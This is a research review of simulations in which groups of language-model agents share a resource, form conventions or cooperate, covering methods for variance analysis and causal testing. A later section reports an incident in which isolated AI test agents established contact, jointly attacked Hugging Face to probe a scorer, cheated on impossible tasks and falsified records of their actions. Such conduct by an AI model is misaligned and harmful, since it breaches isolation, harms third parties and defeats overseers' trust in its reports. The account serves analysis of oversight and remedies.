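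Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, running each five times in three versions of the simulation: a fishery, a pasture and a river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%), and most models never did. The models did better with the fishery than with the pasture or river, although the arithmetic was identical in all three. When a selfish newcomer joined after three months, GPT-4o kept the resource going in 5 of 15 runs (33.3%), but a difference of three runs could easily be due to chance. Piatti and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next word. Their runs probably vary less than those of agents deployed at higher temperatures.

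Replications since then have changed the models, prompts and rules. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, confirmed which of the original models passed and failed in the fishery and added newer ones. They then turned the fishery into a shared house in which trash accumulates and the residents must remove it, keeping the same mathematical structure. They also tested a sentence from the original study, which warns agents that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. These are the average numbers of months survived for some of the models:

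| Model | Fishery | Fishery with the warning | Trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Curvo and colleagues also ran the trash scenario with eight models that had failed in the fishery, and five of them survived every run. They suggest that the agents were averse to losses, and they noticed that agents in the house discussed taking turns, as people do with chores. Whatever the reason, the conclusion that these five models can't sustain a shared resource depends on using the fishery prompt rather than the equivalent trash prompt.

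Piatti and colleagues presented the warning as a form of moral reasoning in which agents ask what would happen if everybody did the same. But the warning also supplies the sustainable amount, which the agents would otherwise have to calculate, so its effect does not show whether they had lacked moral reasoning or arithmetic. Another replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025), tested prompts with different levels of abstraction and found that explicit limits helped older models considerably, while newer ones coped better with implicit limits. Arithmetic is therefore probably part of the explanation, at least for older models.

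Simulations with the same survival time can still differ in other outcomes. When Curvo and colleagues translated the prompts into Japanese, DeepSeek-V3 still survived all 12 months, but each agent's total catch fell from 119 tons to 86. Their reproduction used only three runs per condition, and three survivals out of three are compatible with a collapse probability of up to 63%.

More capable models do not necessarily cooperate more. Van Erven and colleagues found that models trained to reason did better in GovSim than general-purpose models of similar size. But *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a study of a game in which agents contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish those who don't. There, reasoning models avoided paying for punishment and more often free-rode on other agents' contributions. The two results are compatible. In GovSim, even a selfish agent loses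 if the lake collapses in the first month, so better planning helps everybody, while in the other game each agent gains by letting others contribute.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* also points out that every GovSim agent has the same role and right to harvest, and instead studies agents with unequal power. Other recent work changes who can communicate. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes both the discussion and the warning, so agents can coordinate only through the catches they observe. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies the relationships between agents and arranges them in chains, stars and trees, with five runs per condition.

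Collapse is a failure of cooperation only if the agents could have avoided it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) therefore compares its agents' use of a shared energy supply with the best plan a central planner could have made. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) includes a fishery that can't support all five agents through fishing alone. The agents write laws as short programs and vote on them. They readily found a solution, drafting laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but they almost never voted to pass them.

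Simulations with more detailed environments are also sensitive to the choice of language model. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) compares four ways of simulating communities that farm along a river and fish in a lake. Only the version with taxes on overuse sustained both activities. The results also changed with the language model and the behaviour specified in the prompt. However, in one version, QwQ-32B produced the same strategies whether it was prompted to be balanced or rational.

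Together these studies show that collapse is possible under many configurations, but they don't show how common it is across them. Most compare a few models or a few prompts and seldom vary both at once.

### Dividing the variance between models, wordings and seeds

Suppose a modeller draws models and wordings at random from two long lists, runs GovSim with each combination, and records the share of the 12 months that the fishery survives. The variance of this output is 0.10, made up as follows:

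| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.04 | 40% |
| Wording | 0.01 | 10% |
| Interaction of model and wording | 0.03 | 30% |
| Seed | 0.02 | 20% |

Prompt wording has a first-order index of 0.1 but a total-order index of 0.4, because a wording that helps one model may harm another. A modeller who looks only at the first-order index would therefore think wording unimportant. No wording is reliably safe across models, so an operator who switches models needs to retest a prompt that prevented collapse with the old one.

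Averaging 30 seeds reduces the seed's contribution to the variance from 0.02 to 0.0007 and leaves the other 0.08 unchanged. A study of one model with one wording and 30 seeds would report a standard error of √0.0007, or about 0.026. That is correct for that model and wording, but as an estimate of the average over all the models and wordings, the result has a standard error of √0.0807, or about 0.28, which is 11 times as large.

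With M models, W wordings and S seeds for every combination, the variance of the overall average is

0.04/M + 0.01/W + 0.03/(MW) + 0.02/(MWS)

The modeller can therefore get a much smaller standard error by spreading the same 30 runs across several models. Five models with three wordings each and two seeds per wording give a standard error of 0.12. One model with 15 wordings and two seeds per wording gives 0.21, because adding wordings can't make up for testing only one model. Each combination of model and wording needs at least two seeds, because otherwise the modeller can't separate their interaction from chance.

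Five models are too few to measure the variance between models well. If the models' averages followed a normal distribution, the true variance could be anywhere from about a third of the estimate to eight times it. The shares of variance also depend on which models and prompts are included. Ten close paraphrases will make wording look unimportant, just as a narrow range does for a numerical parameter. A modeller can reduce this problem by asking several people to write prompts independently from the same brief before anyone has seen results.

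A fully crossed design, which runs every combination of the inputs, soon becomes expensive. Five models, ten wordings, three memory formats and two layouts make 300 configurations, and 30 seeds for each would take 9,000 runs. In June 2023, Williams and Hosseinichimeh's simulation cost about $2 and took over two hours per run. At those rates the design would cost $18,000 and take about two years on one computer. With three seeds per configuration, it would cost $1,800 and take 75 days. Using fewer seeds loses little when comparing models and prompts, since each combination of a model and a wording still gets 18 runs across the formats and layouts. More seeds are worthwhile for estimating the probability of collapse in a particular configuration.

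### Why copies do not average out

A large population of agents smooths out the peculiarities of any one of them only if their errors are independent, and copies of the same model share its peculiarities. In Curvo and colleagues' fishery, for example, all five GPT-4o-mini agents took exactly 20 tons in the first month. They emptied the lake by dividing all the fish equally instead of leaving half to breed. Adding more agents that divided the lake in the same way would also have emptied it.

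More generally, suppose that each agent's catch differs from the sustainable amount by an error b that all copies share and an error that is its own. If these have variances of 4 and 9, the variance of the average error among n agents is

4 + 9/n

The variance of the agents' average error is 5.8 with five agents and still about 4 with a thousand. If the errors were independent, each with the same total variance of 13, averaging a thousand agents would reduce the variance to 0.013. Because the variance never falls below 4 for copies of the same model, the average of any number of them is no more reliable than that of about three independent agents (13/4 = 3.25).

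New seeds do not help either, because the shared error is the same in every run. Mixing models may help if they do not share the same fault. Curvo and colleagues found that one GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents reduced its catch after talking to them, and the fishery survived. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the fishery survived in only one of three runs, and with three it collapsed after a month. But one GPT-4o-mini agent among four GPT-4-turbo agents also led to collapse, although GPT-4-turbo had always succeeded by itself. The effect of a mixture is therefore hard to predict from tests on each model separately.

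Language-model agents tend to be more alike than people, though groups of people also share habits. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares simulated cooperation with data from human experiments and finds that the agents' outcomes vary less than people's, a result that held for more than one model. Cooperation also differed between models, and between original and modified versions of the same model. A simulation can match the average level of human cooperation and still be wrong about how much groups differ, which matters for claims about the chance that a group fails.

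### Agents as people and agents as themselves

The meaning of sensitivity to a prompt depends on whom the agents represent. If they stand in for people, a result that depends on the prompt's layout is an artefact. A real fishing captain has no written persona, so changing an agent's persona from prose to bullet points doesn't correspond to any change in the captain. The modeller should look for conclusions that hold under every reasonable layout. Averaging over layouts isn't enough, because there is no reason to expect the average to describe real captains.

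If the claim is about AI agents that companies will deploy, the prompt is part of what is being studied. An agent that cooperates when its instructions are in prose and defects when they are in a list will do the same in use, just as a few words in a prompt can change the prices that agents charge. This sensitivity is then a property of the agent, and it should concern operators, who may cause cooperation to collapse by tidying up the instructions. Some sensitivity can still be an artefact of the simulation, for example if it uses a layout that no operator would choose.

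For such a claim, there is a population of prompts to sample from, at least in principle. The modeller can collect prompts from operators or published templates and test them in proportion to their use. The same applies to models, temperatures and memory formats. Sampling whole configurations is best, because operators who use a particular model may also prefer a particular kind of prompt, and crossing every model with every prompt would include combinations that never occur.

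The modeller must also know who meets whom. Suppose that 90% of operators write the persona in Ye and colleagues' experiment as prose and 10% as a list, and that the GPT-5.2 agents meet at random. Both personas are prose in 81% of meetings, both are lists in 1%, and the formats differ in 18%. Ye and colleagues tested only matched pairs, and found cooperation of 98.2% with prose and 23.0% with lists. Overall cooperation could therefore be anywhere from 80% to 98%, depending on how often mixed pairs cooperate. Testing mixed pairs would narrow this range far more than running more replicates of the matched ones.

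An average over typical prompts may still be the wrong output for a safety claim, because if one widely copied template leads to collapse, every group that uses it may fail at about the same time. The modeller should then report the worst result among the prompts in common use, with enough replicates of that configuration to rule out chance.

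## Explaining collective failures of language-model agents

Measuring how often agents collude or exhaust a resource does not explain why they do it. When agents follow coded rules, the rival explanations are other rules that could produce the same behaviour. Language models add further explanations, because they have learned from published research on collective behaviour and follow instructions in ordinary language.

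Suppose all the agents in a group end up using the same word. Each agent may have adjusted to those it met. The agents may have recognised a published experiment and behaved as its subjects did. The instructions may have steered them towards agreement, much as the warning in the shared fishery gave agents a safe catch limit. Or the code around the agents may have deleted the other words from their memories. Each explanation fits the same macro pattern, so running the same simulation again can't show which is right.

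### How groups of agents settle on a word

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) simulated the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form, with groups of 24 agents all based on the same language model. In their version, the program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt described a game with one other player and never mentioned a group. It also listed the agent's last five rounds, with both players' choices and the points.

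Groups based on each of the four models settled on a single letter, and so did groups of up to 200 agents. When the only choices were Q and M, agents with an empty memory chose each about equally often, yet the groups favoured M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias without individual bias.

They traced the bias to the way agents react to failure. Agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of first rounds, statistically indistinguishable from half. After failing with M and then Q, they returned to M 84.8% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, they returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely two-round histories, the probability of choosing M in the third round was 56.3%. Agents were then more likely to match on M, and they nearly always repeated a choice that had just succeeded.

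In another experiment, some agents always used the rival letter. For one model, a convention was overturned when these agents made up about 2% of the group (one agent in 48), while for another it took 67%. Groups based on Llama 3.1 that started with everyone using Q switched to M without any such agents.

### Two objections and the reply

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) disputed the interpretation. They say a line in the simulation code cuts an agent's word list to the matched word after each success. If so, the program makes further matches more likely whatever the language model contributes.

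Their other objection is that the models may recognise the experiment. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. Most of the models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but fewer correctly predicted the convergence. The models can therefore recognise the game when asked, but the test does not show that they use this information while playing.

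In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) do not deny that the program contains the memory rule, which they call a standard part of the naming game. This is hard to reconcile with their original paper, which describes the rule only for the theoretical model they compare with the language models. They also argue that the rule does not make agreement trivial. If 24 agents pair up and choose between Q and M at random, about six pairs will match, three on each letter. The group could never agree if those agents then kept their letters forever.

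A later experiment answers the objection about memory more directly. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used a memory that drops only the oldest round when full. With two words and five remembered rounds, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. They measured how likely each model was to choose each word given each memory, then simulated groups from these probabilities. In 41 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached consensus. The memory rule is therefore not needed for a convention to form, at least with two words. The rule also treats both words alike, so it cannot by itself explain why a group prefers one of them.

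The reply's other arguments concern recall. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were playing against one player or a population, the models always answered one player. This is evidence against the idea that the agents were acting out what they had read about populations, but they could still have read that repeating a successful choice is a good strategy in two-player games.

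The experiments with committed minorities show that agents respond to what they encounter instead of converging on a predetermined word. These experiments do not answer the objection about memory, because theoretical naming games that include the memory rule also have tipping points. Earlier models put the critical share between 10% and 40%, so the range of 2% to 67% is a poor match, although according to the reply the tipping points match those in earlier research. The mismatch is better evidence against recall than a close match would have been.

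The spontaneous switch from Q to M is also difficult to explain by recall, since an agent that had learned to repeat successes should have kept Q. The collective bias is the strongest evidence against recall, because the agents could not have learned to prefer M from any published experiment. However, the bias does not come from interaction alone, since Flint and colleagues reproduced it from the responses of single models to different memories. The tendency was already present in individual agents, but a test with an empty memory missed it because it lacked the histories that interaction produced.

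The agents may still have learned from research on such games to repeat successes and abandon failures. The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same text, with all work on coordination games removed for one of them, and compare the groups they form. This would be very expensive for a large model but feasible for a small one. A cheaper test would change the rules so that a word earns nothing in the round after it succeeds. Agents that relied on the remembered strategy would keep repeating successful words and gain nothing, while agents that worked from the stated payoffs would switch. Switching would show that recall does not override the agents' instructions, though it might still have guided them in the original game.

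Flint Ashery and colleagues say they do not use the models as substitutes for people. Recall, like sensitivity to prompts, then counts as part of the agents' own behaviour. It would be a problem mainly if the agents behaved differently in real tasks that don't resemble a textbook game.

### Adding one rule at a time

Modellers can also test an explanation by adding a single rule and seeing what changes. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this, called RePair, in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*. It has four steps:

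1. Adjust the simulation without the rule until it runs correctly and the outcome has room to move in either direction.
2. Write the rule as a sentence for the agents' prompts, and record in advance which way it should move the outcome.
3. Compare each run that includes the sentence with a matched run that leaves it out but has the same model, agent profiles and description of the world.
4. Read the traces, which are the logged records of what each agent saw, wrote and did.

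Liu and colleagues tested 23 rules in four simulated worlds: a neighbourhood where households could move away, a common fund, a group discussion, and a series of common-fund games with changing partners. For 12 of the rules, the whole 90% interval for the effect lay in the predicted direction. If none of the rules had any effect, chance would produce about one such result, so most of the 12 effects are probably real.

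A one-sentence instruction can change how agents behave even when interaction between them plays no part. In the common-fund world, agents had 20 credits each period, and every credit that one of them contributed returned 0.4 credits to each of the four members. The contributor therefore lost 0.6 credits for each credit contributed. Without an added rule, agents contributed something in 84.8% of their decisions. Telling them to take the option that left them with the most credits reduced this by 78.6 percentage points. The instruction caused this collapse in cooperation, since any agent could have worked out that it should stop contributing without observing the others.

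The code around the agents can matter as much. When households in the neighbourhood world could take any number of actions, at least one household decided to move in only one of six trial runs. When each had to choose exactly one action, this happened in all six. Liu and colleagues kept the one-action version, which is reasonable for comparing rules, but a prediction of how many households leave would depend on which version was used.

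### How far the wording changes the result

The common-fund study covered 268 configurations, divided equally among four models, and used 26 wordings of each rule. One rule said that agents disliked ending a period with less than the others. On average, it had almost no effect on how often they contributed, but half the wordings moved the contribution rate in the opposite direction to the prediction. Moving the sentence from the end of the profile to near the beginning lowered its effect by 10.9 percentage points.

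The split between wordings is weaker evidence of sensitivity than it looks. The average effect across 268 configurations had a standard error of 1.7 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points (1.7 × √268) between single configurations. A typical wording appeared in about ten configurations, so its estimated effect has a standard error of roughly 9 points. If all 26 wordings had the same near-zero effect, about half would still appear to work in the wrong direction by chance. The most extreme wordings may well have different effects, but showing this would take more runs of each.

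A modeller can identify the most influential rule with fewer configurations than the full study used. When Liu and colleagues redrew smaller samples from their results, eight configurations were always enough to identify it, but samples of 40 matched the full study's conclusions on all five rules only 80% of the time.

### What traces can rule out

Traces are most useful when an explanation requires events to happen in a particular order. In the world with changing partners, 16 agents played at four tables for five periods, and no two shared a table twice. Between periods, each agent saw what the others at its last table had contributed. One rule told agents that they tended to do what the people around them had been doing, and it raised the average contribution by 1.76 credits. An obvious explanation is that generous agents led others to give more, and those others carried the habit to new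 tables.

Contributions in the first period were already 7.3 credits with the rule and 5.7 without it. No agent had seen anyone else's contribution at that point, so imitation can't explain this difference. If this 1.6-credit gap had persisted, it would account for nearly all of the average effect. Imitation might still have added to the effect later, which could be tested by repeating the comparison with the other agents' contributions hidden.

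A trace may also show that the agents never did what the rule describes. A rule about getting to know new neighbours was meant to narrow the gap between the rates at which white and Black households moved away. Instead, the share of actions directed at neighbours fell from 43% to 34%, and the rule had no clear effect on the gap. This result is poor evidence against the theory that contact improves relations, because the simulation did not produce the contact.

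Agents sometimes act as the rule describes without producing the expected result. Telling agents in the common-fund world that they were willing to pay to make a point added 15.6 acts of punishment per run. Agents then contributed less often, by 2.7 percentage points, but the average contribution rose by 1.45 credits. Whether punishment supported cooperation therefore depends on whether cooperation is measured by how often agents contributed or by their average contribution. A trace that fits an explanation supports it less strongly than a conflicting trace counts against it, because other explanations may predict the same sequence.

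### The attack on Hugging Face

A real collective failure occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

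METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their tests. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers before the attack. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, but the scorer did not check how answers were obtained.

The tasks contributed to the failure. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given one of these targets. OpenAI's instructions did not ask for an attack and allowed only the intended approach. But once the agents were in contact, they also sent one another requests and assignments.

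Contact clearly increased the scale of the attack. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined in, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. But about 95% of the agents involved came from a single research model, so they may have acted alike partly because they were copies, not only because they influenced each other.

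OpenAI had found agents misusing the same internal service in early July. It tried to fix this on 6 July by replacing the service with a fresh copy, which erased the agents' messages. Testing resumed the next day, and by 8 July agents were exchanging messages again, so the behaviour could start without the old messages. The model, the tasks and the shared service had stayed much the same, so this episode can't separate their effects.

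### How far to trust the records

METR estimates that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, because agents had experimented with disguising their actions. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones. The agents showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, which makes that reasoning somewhat more credible, though it may not fully explain why they acted.

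Because there was so much material, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR reports that the AI readers made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. It noticed no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have detected it.

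The records are good evidence of what happened and in what order, but even perfect records could not settle the main question of what would have happened with solvable tasks or proper isolation. OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the message board or the attack, so they include no comparable group of agents that worked alone. The incident also happened only once, and the investigators could not run the main model again.

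### Matching the remedy to the explanation

Researchers could separate the explanations by rerunning the test in a sealed copy of the environment and changing one condition at a time:

| Main cause | Expected result of the rerun | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Agents break the rules even when they work alone on solvable tasks | Retrain or replace the model |
| The tasks and instructions | Rule-breaking largely disappears when every task has a solution | Remove impossible tasks and let agents report that they are stuck |
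| Contact between agents | Isolated agents may cheat on their own tasks but do not mount a joint attack | Enforce isolation or restrict what agents can send each other |

The causes may also interact, so the reruns should include every combination of the conditions. For example, if an attack requires both impossible tasks and contact, removing either will prevent it.

Isolation is probably worth enforcing whatever the cause, because it limits the damage. But if the model has learned to cheat whenever a task seems impossible, each isolated agent will still cheat on its own. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants root cause investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

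Isolation would not have helped in the common-fund world, where agents stopped contributing because of the prompt's instruction to keep as many credits as possible. An operator would have to change that instruction. The bias towards M came from how the model responded to its own history, so correcting it would require a different model or a different form of memory.

### Questions to ask about a prediction

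The same few questions apply to any published prediction of collective failure. Here they are for the claim that groups of language-model agents develop biases that tests on single agents miss:

| Question | Answer for collective bias |
|---|---|
| What counts as the predicted outcome? | More runs end in agreement on one word than on the other. In the later study, agreement means matches in 98% of recent interactions |
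| Does a single agent already behave this way? | Not with an empty memory, but it does after some histories |
| Could the instructions produce it? | They reward matching but favour neither word |
| Could the surrounding code produce it? | Probably not. The program shuffles the order of the words, and the bias also appears without the disputed memory rule |
| Could the agents be recalling it? | Unlikely, since the preferred word differs between models |
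| Do the traces show the proposed steps in order? | Yes. Choices are balanced in the first two rounds and lean towards M in the third |
| How widely did the researchers test it? | Seven models, several prompt styles and many group sizes |
| Does the test resemble the situation in the prediction? | Only loosely. Identical agents meet at random, and the prompt asks what a player should choose |

The claim is well supported for these simulations, but applying it to a real system requires particular attention to group size. Flint and colleagues found that Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a company that plans to deploy 1,000 agents can't rely on a test with 24.

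If the company found a harmful bias, rewriting the prompt might not remove it, since Flint Ashery and colleagues still found biased agreement after rewriting theirs as a list and as a narrative. Changing the model could reverse the bias. Groups based on Qwen and Phi settled on "her" over "his", while those based on GPT-4o and Llama did the opposite. Mixing models with opposite preferences might weaken the bias, but the company would have to test this itself because every group in both studies consisted of copies of one model.
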